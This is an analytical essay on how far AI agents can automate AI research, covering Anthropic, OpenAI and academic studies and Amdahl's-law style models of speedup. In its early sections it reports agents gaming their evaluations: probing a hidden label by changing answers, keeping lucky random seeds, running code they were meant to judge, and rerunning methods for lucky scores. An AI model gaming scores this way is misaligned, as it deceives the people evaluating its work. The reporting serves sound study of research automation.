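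*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes how agents at Anthropic looked for better ways to train a strong model using labels from a weaker one. The models being trained had to judge which of two chatbot answers was better. Results were scored by performance gap recovered (PGR), where 0 matches the weak model and 1 matches the strong model trained on correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then proposed their own ideas, ran the experiments and shared their findings, and they reached 0.97 within five days for about $18,000.

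The gap between 0.23 and 0.97 overstates the agents' advantage. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, while two people working eight-hour days would have put in about 112. The people tuned existing methods, whereas the agents could invent new ones and had the people's code to start from. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring an unlimited number of times, so the test data guided their search.

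People also gave each agent a vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached a little under three times the human score. More detailed guidance made things worse. When the team prescribed a sequence of steps, agents rushed into full experiments instead of first trying an idea in a small test.

The agents found several ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. Some uncovered a hidden label by changing one answer and checking whether the score rose. Others trained with many random seeds, kept the model that happened to score highest and used it to train the next. On the coding task, agents ran programs that the student model was supposed to judge for correctness. Anthropic disqualified the cheating entries it detected. Limiting submissions stopped these tricks only when the limit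 was around ten over hundreds of hours.

The best method carried over to other tasks, though less well to code than to math. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the project, reports a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code, the latter still about twice the human result. The second-best method reached 0.75 on math but worsened results on code. According to Wen and colleagues, it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code.

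Anthropic then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. The score rose by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full report identifies it as one that had scored 0.78, not the one that scored 0.97. Wen and colleagues attribute the small gain to how they extracted the model's preferences between answers, which gave too weak a signal to correct the labels. The method's high score on small models was not enough to produce a clear gain on Sonnet 4, though a single trial can't establish why.

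### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

A later Anthropic project kept the fixed score but made it harder to exploit. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to train small open models out of ten kinds of unwanted behavior, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each behavior, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one H200.

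Three to five benchmarks measured each behavior. On each benchmark, the agents' score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed:

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that closed 80 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero. An automatic check rejected methods that significantly worsened the model's general abilities, and a monitor rejected code that copied answers from a stronger model.

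The best methods closed between 26 percent (for sycophancy) and 96 percent (for reward hacking) of the gap. For all ten behaviors, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large. Improvements did not generalize when agents optimized only one benchmark, so the success depended partly on people having chosen several good measures.

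For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the behaviors. Each researcher had up to eight hours, and the project team implemented and tested the ideas. For each of the seven behaviors, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

However, the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents tried about 150 methods per behavior. If 150 methods were equally good, noise alone would put the best score about 2.6 standard deviations above its true value. For three of the seven behaviors, every human idea either scored zero or failed the check on general abilities. A researcher who could run the check might have fixed some of those failures. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

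The size of the agents' lead on deception depends on which results are compared. Anthropic reports that agents closed 85 percent of the gap, averaged over the best method from each of several runs, and that human researchers closed 20 percent, averaged over six individual ideas. Anthropic also says that the agents' best method did 20 percent better than the best human proposal, which implies that this proposal closed roughly 70 percent of the gap.

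A separate experiment tested whether agents benefit from human research judgment when the score is fixed. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and 30 from an idea the agents chose, and the two groups did about equally well. Both had access to the same survey of published methods, so this only suggests that one more human idea adds little to what the literature already offers. The agents relied heavily on that literature, and 98 percent of their methods for sycophancy used one published technique. Requiring more novel methods improved the result for power seeking but worsened it for sycophancy in simulated conversations that the agents hadn't optimized for.

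Cheating was less common than in the first project, or at least detected less often. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, 26 of which involved rerunning the same method in the hope of a lucky score.

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model, allowing it to change only the training data. In about 60 hours, it closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the released model. This was better than the result of the earlier trial on Sonnet 4, probably in part because the agent searched on the production model instead of importing a method from a small one. But the agent was optimizing the same automated audit that the team used for the comparison, while Anthropic's production training has to serve many other purposes.

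### Two papers that their judges rejected

Neither Anthropic project required the agents to decide what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents no score and asked for a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. They took the main questions from two unpublished submissions to NeurIPS, one such conference, and had the submissions' authors grade the agents' papers.

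One question was about language models' personas, including how well developers can control them. The other was how to build a detector for when a model for tabular data is given an unfamiliar kind of data. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 for model use, GPUs for experiments and full web access. Neither agent could look up the answer, because the papers weren't public.

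The agents did the engineering almost entirely without help, though people had to fix one bug in the scaffold. The agents repaired broken GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote code to reproduce every result. Before the test, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers. The paper on personas received a 2 on a scale from 1 to 6, and the one on tables received a 1. The next table lists some of the main objections, along with comments from an AI reviewer that the agents could consult as they worked.

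| Paper | Original author's objection | AI reviewer's comment |
|---|---|---|
| Personas | The traits studied look hand-picked | The traits are the easiest possible case |
| Personas | The measure is weak and may be circular | A fixed word list may measure topic instead of verbosity |
| Personas | The training data is small and poorly justified | Harmless training data makes the result nearly true by definition |
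| Tables | A few failed signals don't prove that none exist | Six hand-designed statistics can't rule out an advantage |
| Tables | The paper makes no original positive contribution | The result largely confirms an existing belief |

Both authors also found the writing very hard to follow, even after the team had asked the agents for a clearer version. The papers exceeded the page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review.

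Both authors thought the agents' initial hypotheses resembled their own early approaches, so poor first ideas weren't the main reason the agents failed. The agents tested these hypotheses on small or artificial data and gave them up too soon. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches to building a detector, dropped them all within 14 hours, and then argued that no such detector could exist.

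The AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded to its criticism by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, because they gave the fatal objections about the same weight as the many minor ones. Neither agent started again with a new approach, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

This suggests that current models are better at recognizing poor research than at repairing it. If so, an AI reviewer might serve as the verifier that open-ended research lacks, and developers could use it for reinforcement learning. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. The AI reviewer also mostly recommended a weak reject, which was too generous.

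### How fair the grading was

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers, both of which may have made them harsher. Blind review would avoid this bias, but its decisions are inconsistent. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers. About half the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the successes. One of three papers from Sakana's AI Scientist scored high enough for acceptance at a 2025 workshop, but a single success is weak evidence of how reliably a system does good research.

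The agents may also have needed more time, since the original authors had worked for months. Kirgis and colleagues doubt more time would have helped, because the main complaints were about the choice of data and the reasoning. The task also required the agents to produce a paper, which may have encouraged them to write up a negative result instead of admitting they had no answer.

The scaffold is another possible explanation. A bug forced the agent working on tables to restart its session 14 times, and it lost some of its working memory each time. The team therefore repeated that question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold. The new agent improved on the first by finding a dataset with a natural change in it, but its experiments were again too small to support its conclusions, and it made no new contribution. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, before it could properly test its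 best candidate.

Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some core team members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. They released the reviews and most of the materials so others could check their interpretation. Anthropic's limits on Claude Fable 5 kept them from testing the company's strongest model.

### Choosing the next step

A full paper involves hundreds of decisions, so its grade can't show which ones the agent got wrong. Anthropic tested Claude models on single decisions from its researchers' sessions with Claude between January and March 2026. The sessions involved open-ended questions, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each one, Anthropic found a point where the researcher had taken a detour. Each model received the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which had access to the session's outcome, judged whether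 the proposal or the researcher's choice was better.

The judge preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's next move in 51 percent of 129 comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview's in 64 percent. Anthropic had chosen moments when the researcher's decision had turned out badly, which made it easier for the models to win, so these percentages don't show that the models have better research judgment than people. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

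The two results can be combined. If a share q of all decisions are detours, and the model wins 64 percent of those and 20 percent of the rest, its overall share of wins is

0.64q + 0.20(1 − q)

The model would win more than half the time only if researchers went wrong in more than 68 percent of their decisions. If they went wrong in 10 percent, it would win about 24 percent of the time. This calculation is rough because Anthropic doesn't give the 20 percent figure for each model, and many ordinary decisions fall between a detour and a strong move.

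The judging may also favor the models because the judge knew that the researcher's choice had led to a detour, while nobody carried out the model's proposal, which could have led to a worse one. The improvement from 51 to 64 percent is more informative than either percentage because all the models faced the same moments, but with 129 comparisons, each percentage has a standard error of about 4 points.

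### Research work inside OpenAI

These tests use questions that outsiders or evaluators picked. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) instead looks at the tasks that the company's researchers give to agents. OpenAI says that, by its own measurements, it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

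An AI classifier estimated how long each task would have taken a person and whether the agent succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. This is compatible with OpenAI's definition, since an intern works under supervision, though it means these successes were often the joint work of a person and an agent. These tasks are also shorter than the longest tasks in the definition.

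The success rates also leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This probably removes much of the open-ended work, because the value of an exploratory experiment may stay unclear for months, whereas a fix to a crashed job can be checked by running it again. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text agents produced, and OpenAI says that people still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

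The futurist Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's data as evidence against forecasts of very rapid progress. Those forecasts often extrapolate METR's task horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system completes at a given success rate. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real research is messier than the tasks in such benchmarks, which favor work that a program can mark right or wrong. He finds that OpenAI's horizon at 80 percent success grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

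The two horizons measure different things, however, because METR chooses its tasks in advance, while OpenAI's researchers decide what to hand over. If they delegate harder or vaguer work as agents improve, OpenAI's measured horizon could grow slowly even while ability rises quickly. OpenAI also tightened its security rules for its strongest model in August, which may have kept some researchers from using it. Four months is also a short period for judging a trend.

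Newer evidence from Anthropic appears to point the other way. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes a METR report on the company's internal progress. METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 percent of a recent acceleration in that progress. The report relies on unpublished data and Anthropic's own index of model ability. Even if the guess is right, agents could have produced the acceleration by doing the engineering and running experiments faster while people still chose the research directions.

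### Where performance falls

The clearest contrast is between two studies that both used Claude Opus 4.8. With a score to raise, agents outperformed the one-shot ideas of 28 researchers. Without one, an agent gave up good hypotheses too early and kept working on poor ones. Agents can use a score to judge when an approach has failed and when another is worth more effort. On the two NeurIPS questions they had to decide this themselves, and most of the trouble came from those decisions, judging by the original authors' assessments and the logs. The agents handled the coding in both studies, so coding doesn't explain the drop.

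Part of the contrast may come from what the agents were compared against. The 28 researchers had a working day and no feedback, while the NeurIPS authors had months and judged the agents by the standard of a top conference. Many human researchers would also fail to produce such a paper in six days. Still, agents can fall behind even when a program does the scoring, as in RE-Bench, where people overtook them as the time limit increased.

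The samples are also very small. The weak-to-strong project covered one problem, with two people as the human baseline. Kirgis and colleagues tested two questions in five runs, two of which were pilots without extended reasoning, and the original authors graded only two of the resulting papers. The tests of single decisions came from one company and used its own model as the judge. None of these studies gave the same agents the same question with and without a score, a comparison that would show how much of the drop comes from the missing score.

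## How much automating performance engineering alone can speed up AI research

If agents did all the performance engineering at an AI developer and people did everything else, how much research sped up would depend on the share of the research process that performance engineering takes up, and on which other parts get faster when code runs faster.

### Amdahl's law

The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the basic argument about parallel computers in 1967. Let a process take one unit of time, and let p be the share of that time that goes to one part of it. If that part becomes s times as fast, it takes p/s, while the rest still takes 1 − p. The speedup of the whole process is the old time divided by the new time:

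S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

S can't exceed 1/(1 − p), the Amdahl bound, however large s becomes. If a part takes 10 percent of the time, doubling its speed gives an overall speedup of 1.05x, making it ten times as fast gives 1.10x, and finishing it instantly gives 1.11x. An agent that does this part a hundred times as fast as an engineer would therefore speed up the whole only slightly more than one that does it ten times as fast.

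The bound also implies that a process can't become S times as fast unless the changes affect at least 1 − 1/S of its running time. Novikov and colleagues report that the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve, Google's evolutionary search system, to double the training speed of one of its largest models. The changes must therefore have affected at least half of the training time. The model's quality also improved, so some of the changes probably altered what it computes, which goes beyond performance engineering.

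### Staff time, calendar time and computing time

The share p can refer to staff time, calendar time or computing time, and the same work can take up a very different share of each. Suppose 20 people spend 50 weeks developing a model, and two of them spend ten of those weeks writing faster kernels. The kernel work takes 20 of 1,000 person-weeks, or 2 percent of staff time, so automating it could raise output per person by a factor of at most 1.02.

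If the other 18 people can't continue until the kernels are ready, the same work takes up 20 percent of the project's duration, and automating it could make the project 1.25 times as fast. If they have plenty to do in the meantime, automating it doesn't bring the end date forward.

The share of computing time depends on how long the chips spend running the code that the two engineers improve. It has no fixed relation to how long the engineers work, since a change made in an afternoon may affect half of a training run and a month's work may affect only 1 percent.

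### One faster kernel in a Gemini training run

AlphaEvolve's 23 percent speedup of a matrix multiplication kernel cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. These two figures are enough to work out the kernel's share of the run. The time saved is p × (1 − 1/s), so

p = 0.01 / (1 − 1/s)

The answer depends slightly on what 23 percent means. A 23 percent speedup usually means 1.23x, but Alexander Novikov told VentureBeat that the team had improved the kernel's running time by 23 percent, which could mean it takes 23 percent less time.

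| Meaning of "23 percent" | Kernel speedup | Kernel's share of training time | Amdahl bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 percent faster | 1.23x | 5.3% | 1.06x |
| 23 percent less time | 1.30x | 4.3% | 1.05x |

Rounding matters more than the choice of definition. If the 1 percent was rounded from anything between 0.5 and 1.5 percent, the first row's share could be between 2.7 and 8.0 percent, and its bound between 1.03x and 1.09x.

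The 1.06x bound limits what anyone can gain by perfecting this one matrix multiplication kernel. A training run uses many kernels, and if agents made all of them 1.23 times as fast, the run would also be 1.23 times as fast, apart from any time the chips spend waiting or exchanging data. The limit for performance engineering as a whole is therefore higher.

Novikov and colleagues also report that AlphaEvolve cut the time to optimize such kernels from weeks of expert effort to days. This saves staff time, but the research finishes sooner only if somebody was waiting for the kernel.

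### Faster code speeds up every experiment

An estimate based only on the labor saved leaves out the time that researchers gain when their experiments run faster.

In an illustrative research cycle, performance engineering takes 10 percent of the time, other human work takes 40 percent, and waiting for computations takes 50 percent. If agents do the performance engineering instantly, the cycle becomes 1/0.9 = 1.11 times as fast. If their code also makes the computations 1.3 times as fast, the cycle takes 0.4 + 0.5/1.3 = 0.785 of the original time, making it 1.27 times as fast. A 12-month cycle would then take about nine and a half months.

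| Speedup of the computations | Speedup of the whole cycle |
|---|---|
| None | 1.11x |
| 1.01x | 1.12x |
| 1.1x | 1.17x |
| 1.3x | 1.27x |
| 2x | 1.54x |
| 5x | 2.00x |
| No limit | 2.50x |

When computations run more than 1.25 times as fast, the faster code saves more time than eliminating the engineers' work does. In the 1.01x row, which corresponds to the Gemini kernel, nearly all the benefit comes from saved labor.

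The last row is out of reach, because a fixed computation on a given chip can't run faster than the hardware allows. Hazy Research's kernel for a small Llama model already used 78 percent of the chip's memory bandwidth, so a version that moved the same data could be at most 1.28 times as fast. Code for a new research idea may have far more room for improvement, as in the KernelBench example of a promising form of attention that ran five times slower than the standard one. Specialists have usually spent months on the code for the final training run, so the average experiment may gain more from automated performance engineering than the final run.

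Developers also get more computing power by buying it. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimates that computing power grows about threefold a year. At that rate, making all code 1.3 times as fast is equivalent to about 12 weeks of growth.

### Real estimates of the shares

The 50 percent for computing roughly matches a formula that Kwa takes from Ryan Greenblatt, which gives computing a weight of 0.45 in AI research and labor 0.55. The 10 percent for performance engineering is closer to a guess. Kwa assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, roughly the median answer of the people he asked. If that is right, performance engineering should have taken well below half of their time, since it is only part of coding.

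At the low end, METR guesses that optimizing inference for a new architecture would take five engineer-years, or 1 percent of a year's work for an assumed technical staff of 500. If performance engineering took up only 1 percent of the cycle and other labor 49 percent, automating it would speed up the cycle by 1.01x through saved labor alone, or by 1.14x if the computations also ran 1.3 times as fast.

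After his interviews, Owen suggested measuring how researchers spend their time as a natural next step. One interviewee warned that the effect of automation could be much larger or smaller than one would estimate from the hours they spend. Two years later, Cunningham and colleagues still list how research spending is split among people, data and computing as one of the biggest unknowns that AI developers could resolve by publishing data.

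### Where the law's assumptions fail

Amdahl's law gives the speedup for a fixed amount of work, but when optimization takes less effort, developers also optimize code they would previously have left slow. Something similar has already happened in debugging. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes made the company's software more reliable, but they didn't save it four years of work, because nobody would have spent that long on those errors. A calculation that holds the amount of work fixed leaves out this gain in reliability.

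The law also assumes that the steps follow one another. Suppose instead that a team of five has one performance engineer, who works alongside the other four for 50 days, and that the team then waits 50 days for computations. If an agent takes over the engineer's job and the engineer has nothing else to do, the cycle still takes 100 days. If the engineer joins the other four and their 200 person-days of work can be split evenly among five people, that work takes 40 days instead of 50, and the cycle takes 90. That is the same 1.11x speedup as before, but it depends on reassigning the engineer to work they have the skills to do.

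Finally, the share of tasks that agents can do may grow. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two separate effects of better technology. A developer gets more AI research work from each unit of computing, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. Performance engineering contributes directly to the first effect, but it contributes to the second only if the developer uses the savings to build a more capable model.

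### When more of one kind of work can replace another

Under Amdahl's law, research needs its inputs in fixed proportions, so extra performance engineering can't make up for a shortage of anything else. Economists often use a more flexible assumption, the Cobb-Douglas function, which raises each input to the power of its share and multiplies the results together. With a share of 10 percent, ten times as much performance engineering gives 10^0.1 ≈ 1.26 times as much research. The speedup has no ceiling, but doubling research this way would take about a thousand times as much performance engineering.

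Kwa uses a formula that covers both cases:

U = [p × g^(σ−1) + (1 − p)]^(1/(σ−1))

U is the factor by which a researcher's total output rises, p is the share of working time that one kind of work took before AI, and g is the speedup per hour on that work. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one kind of work makes up for less of another. The formula assumes that researchers move their time to wherever it is most valuable. Setting σ to 0 gives Amdahl's law, and as σ approaches 1, the formula approaches the Cobb-Douglas result, g^p. The table applies the formula with p set to 10 percent.

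| σ | Work becomes 10 times as fast | Work becomes 100 times as fast | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Amdahl's law) | 1.10x | 1.11x | 1.11x |
| 0.5 | 1.15x | 1.21x | 1.23x |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1.26x | 1.58x | None |
| 2 | 1.90x | 10.9x | None |

The choice of σ hardly matters for small improvements. If performance engineering becomes 10 percent faster, every row gives a gain of about 1 percent. The rows differ greatly only when one kind of work becomes many times as productive while the others don't change, which is what people expect from AI.

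The last row is hard to believe for performance engineering, because it would mean that enough kernel tuning could replace most of the work of choosing and interpreting experiments. Even in the Cobb-Douglas row, the speedup has a practical ceiling, because engineers run out of useful work once the code approaches the limits of the hardware.

### Whether labor can replace computing

Researchers can move their time from one task to another, but they can't exchange it for more chips. If labor and computing are strong complements, automated labor soon has to wait for experiments to finish. If they are substitutes, more careful thought can replace some experiments.

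Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper over that period relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily substitute one for the other should respond by using much more computing per employee. The relationship they estimate is

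ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/r)

where K is research computing, H is the number of employees, w is the wage and r is the price of computing. If wages double relative to the price of computing, computing per employee should rise by a factor of 2^σ.

Whitfill and Wu's baseline estimate of σ is 2.58, which makes labor and computing strong substitutes. If wages doubled relative to the price of computing, companies would use about six times as much computing per employee. But experiments may be useful only if they are close in size to the largest models, which have grown quickly. Whitfill and Wu therefore also measured computing as the number of near-frontier experiments a company could afford. The cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages, and the estimate of σ was −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make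 labor and experiments perfect complements.

The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the companies don't publish how much computing they use for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training computing, because The Information had reported that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant throughout the data, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate is uncertain too. They describe their robustness checks as giving similar results, but one that calculates computing prices differently lowers the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the line between substitutes and complements.

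The disagreement matters less for performance engineering than for other kinds of research labor, because faster code adds to both inputs. In the cycle above, automation frees a fifth of all working time, so the remaining work gets 1.25 times as many hours, and faster code provides the equivalent of 1.3 times the computing. If research effort doubles whenever both inputs double, as Whitfill and Wu assume, it must rise by a factor of 1.25 to 1.3, whatever σ is. They also allow for diminishing returns when more effort goes into research at the same time. If progress grew only with the square root of effort, a 1.27x increase in effort would speed up progress by 1.13x.

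In one important case, faster code doesn't help researchers learn any faster. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms make research computing and training computing more effective in the same proportion. Faster code does the same. If the developer uses the savings to train a larger model, and useful experiments have to grow along with it, the developer gets a better model but can't run any more of those experiments.

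### Eight times as much code

Data on coding as a whole offer a check on these models. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa asked what the figure implies for research if coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI didn't help with the other half.

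Under Cobb-Douglas, research output rises by the square root of 8, or 2.83x. Other values of the elasticity of substitution, σ, give nearly the same answer, because the volume of code depends on both how fast people can write it and how much time they choose to spend writing it.

| σ | Implied speedup of coding per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Rise in a researcher's output |
|---|---|---|---|
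| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8.0x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |

If researchers had to do as much other work as before for each line of code, they could at most double their output of code, even if coding took no time. An eightfold increase would be impossible. Amdahl's law, which assumes such fixed proportions, therefore describes coding at Anthropic poorly, unless much of the new code is code that nobody would have bothered to write before.

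That is the main objection to the estimate. If AI writes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job, and speeds up unimportant code more than important code, Kwa's estimate drops to between 1.84x and 2.08x. His colleague Nate Rush suggests that wordiness and low-value code might leave only about 2.5 times as much real code, which would give 1.58x under Cobb-Douglas. Kwa's central estimate for a researcher's output is about 2.5x. He notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

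With Greenblatt's weights, the pace of research also rises less than researchers' output does. If computing stays the same, 2.83x the output gives 2.83^0.55 = 1.77x the pace. Doubling the pace would take 3.5x the output.

Survey estimates of how much AI increases researchers' productivity vary widely. In March 2026 the median of 130 Anthropic research employees put their output at about four times what it would be without AI, though the company expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says such a claim, read straightforwardly, means that the company would do equally well without AI if its technical staff worked four hours for every hour they work now. By Greenblatt's formula, that would speed up research 2.14x. But Anthropic said in April that the acceleration was well short of a doubling, so either the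 employees were too optimistic or labor matters less than the formula assumes. In a broader survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had increased the value of their work 2x, and METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. These self-reports call for caution, because participants in an earlier METR trial thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower.

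These figures cover all coding, so performance engineering can account for only part of them. If performance engineering took 10 percent of researchers' time and AI multiplied their output on it by eight, a Cobb-Douglas model would give a speedup of 1.23x for a researcher and 1.12x for research as a whole. But counting lines of code leaves out the benefit of faster experiments. If computations also ran 1.3 times as fast, the speedup for research as a whole would rise from 1.12x to 1.26x.

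### Review as the next bottleneck

People still have to decide whether to use what an agent writes. All four of Owen's interviewees who discussed reliability said they would need to inspect an unreliable AI's work, which could cancel the benefit if it took long enough. Anthropic now expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't keep up with the code Claude generates.

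Amdahl's law needs only one more term to include this. Let c be the time it takes to review a change, as a fraction of the time it takes to write one by hand, and let a be the share of changes that reviewers accept. Each accepted change then costs c/a in review, and

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s + p × c/a)

METR's *Notes* report that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that recent agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, even though the changes passed the tests. If half of the changes are accepted (a = 0.5), p is 10 percent and the agent works instantly, a review that takes 30 percent as long as writing the code by hand (c = 0.3) reduces the gain from 1.11x to 1.04x. If review takes 60 percent as long, the cycle becomes slightly slower than without the agent. The agent saves time only if c is smaller than a.

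This should be less of a problem for performance engineering than for most coding. A program can discard every version that gives wrong results on the test inputs or isn't faster, so people need to review only the few best, starting with those that save the most time. Some changes, such as AlphaEvolve's rule for splitting matrices into blocks, need almost no review because they can't alter the result. However, AlphaEvolve's edits to FlashAttention did need an expert check.

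The larger problem may be the amount of other code to review. If researchers used to spend 5 percent of their time on review, reviewing eight times as much code with the same care would take 40 percent. Anthropic has an automated reviewer read each proposed change, and estimates that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service, leaving the rest for people or better tools to catch.

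### The same change under different assumptions

The next table shows the models' results for the cycle with 10 percent performance engineering, 40 percent other labor and 50 percent computing. The middle column shows the gain from automating the labor, and the last column shows the gain when computations also run 1.3 times as fast.

| Assumption | Labor only | Labor and faster computations |
|---|---|---|
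| Steps follow one another | 1.11x | 1.27x |
| Work overlaps, and freed engineers do nothing else | 1.00x | 1.13x |
| Cobb-Douglas with Greenblatt's weights | 1.13x | 1.27x |
| Whitfill and Wu's σ of 2.58, equal weights | 1.12x | 1.27x |
| Perfect complements, computing is scarce | 1.00x | 1.30x |
| Review costs 60 percent of the original work | 1.04x | 1.18x |
| Savings go into larger experiments | 1.11x | 1.11x |

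These versions all give a speedup of 1.3x or less, and in most of them faster computations contribute at least as much as the saved labor. Once agents have brought the code close to the chip's limits, research continues at the higher speed, but performance engineering can't speed it up further until new hardware or algorithms provide more code to optimize.

Different shares would not change the figures by a large factor. If performance engineering took 20 percent of the cycle and other labor 30 percent, the first row would become 1.25x and 1.46x. With the original shares, doubling the speed of research would require computations to run five times as fast. A fixed computation that already runs at more than a fifth of the hardware's limit cannot be sped up that much.

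## Whether success at optimization predicts success at research

Making research up to 1.3 times as fast would be worth a lot to an AI developer, but success at performance engineering would matter far more if it meant agents would soon do the rest of AI research too. People who call optimization a leading indicator of automated research can mean any of three things, and each needs different evidence.

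### Three claims in one phrase

- **Order:** agents take over optimization before they take over other research work.
- **Cause:** automating optimization helps to automate the rest, for example by making experiments cheaper.
- **Shared ability:** optimization and research draw on the same abilities, so a model that gets better at one also gets better at the other.

Machines overtook people at arithmetic decades before they could write a competent essay. Fast arithmetic also helped make machine writing possible, because language models run on huge amounts of it. But nobody could have used the speed of calculators to predict when a machine would write a good essay, because arithmetic requires few of the abilities that writing does.

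Models could also improve at optimization and research together simply because developers keep making them better in general. Speedups would then be a fair guide to research ability until a developer trained a model specifically for optimization.

### The case for prediction

The main premises come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which uses them to argue that AI research as a whole may become automated. Performance engineering is only one of its examples.

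One premise is that optimization is already a small-scale form of research. In Anthropic's training-code test, Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again, much as a researcher does when improving a training method. However, Anthropic sets the goal and the measure of success in advance, and it reports that Claude is still far behind people at choosing goals. A real model also has to do well on many measures at once. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* that this is a very different skill from improving a single number. He attributes over 90 percent of the difficulty of post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a finished product, to the last 1 to 3 percent of performance. Agents have handled a few measures at once, as in Anthropic's project on ten alignment failures, but people had selected the benchmarks.

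Anthropic also argues that most progress is incremental. Ideas like the transformer arrive years apart, and in between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which agents do well. But a few rare ideas can still produce most of the gain. Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the efficiency gain they could explain to two changes. Anthropic answers that research would speed up even if Claude never learned to choose directions well, because people could spend their time choosing them and each person could steer far more work. That answer supports the cause claim without requiring optimization and research judgment to have anything in common.

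Anthropic lists explaining jokes, working out what other people believe, and solving linguistic riddles as abilities that once lagged and then caught up. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a paper's results from its code and data, success rates rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to nearly 100 percent fifteen months later. Claude's success rate on Anthropic's most open-ended coding tasks, as judged by another Claude model, reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

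This list leaves out abilities that haven't caught up. Lambert thinks models' writing quality has mostly leveled off because readers' preferences conflict, and he expects research ability to level off because the range of possible directions is too wide. "Open-ended" can also describe a problem that is vague at the start but easy to check at the end. In Anthropic's example, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude traced the crashes to one obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix in about two hours, where a person would have needed two to three days. Claude could test each suspicion by rerunning a job, but a researcher choosing next year's direction can't test the choice that way.

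The last premise is that judgment is improving as well, since newer Claude models did better than older ones in Anthropic's test of single research decisions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a broader test, shows that models still have much room to improve. It compared more than 90,000 research proposals from six language models in four fields with the work of human researchers. The models reached about 26 percent of the human level at matching the literature that researchers cited, and 18 percent at matching their ideas. They often chose the same tasks and methods as people but seldom the same concrete approach.

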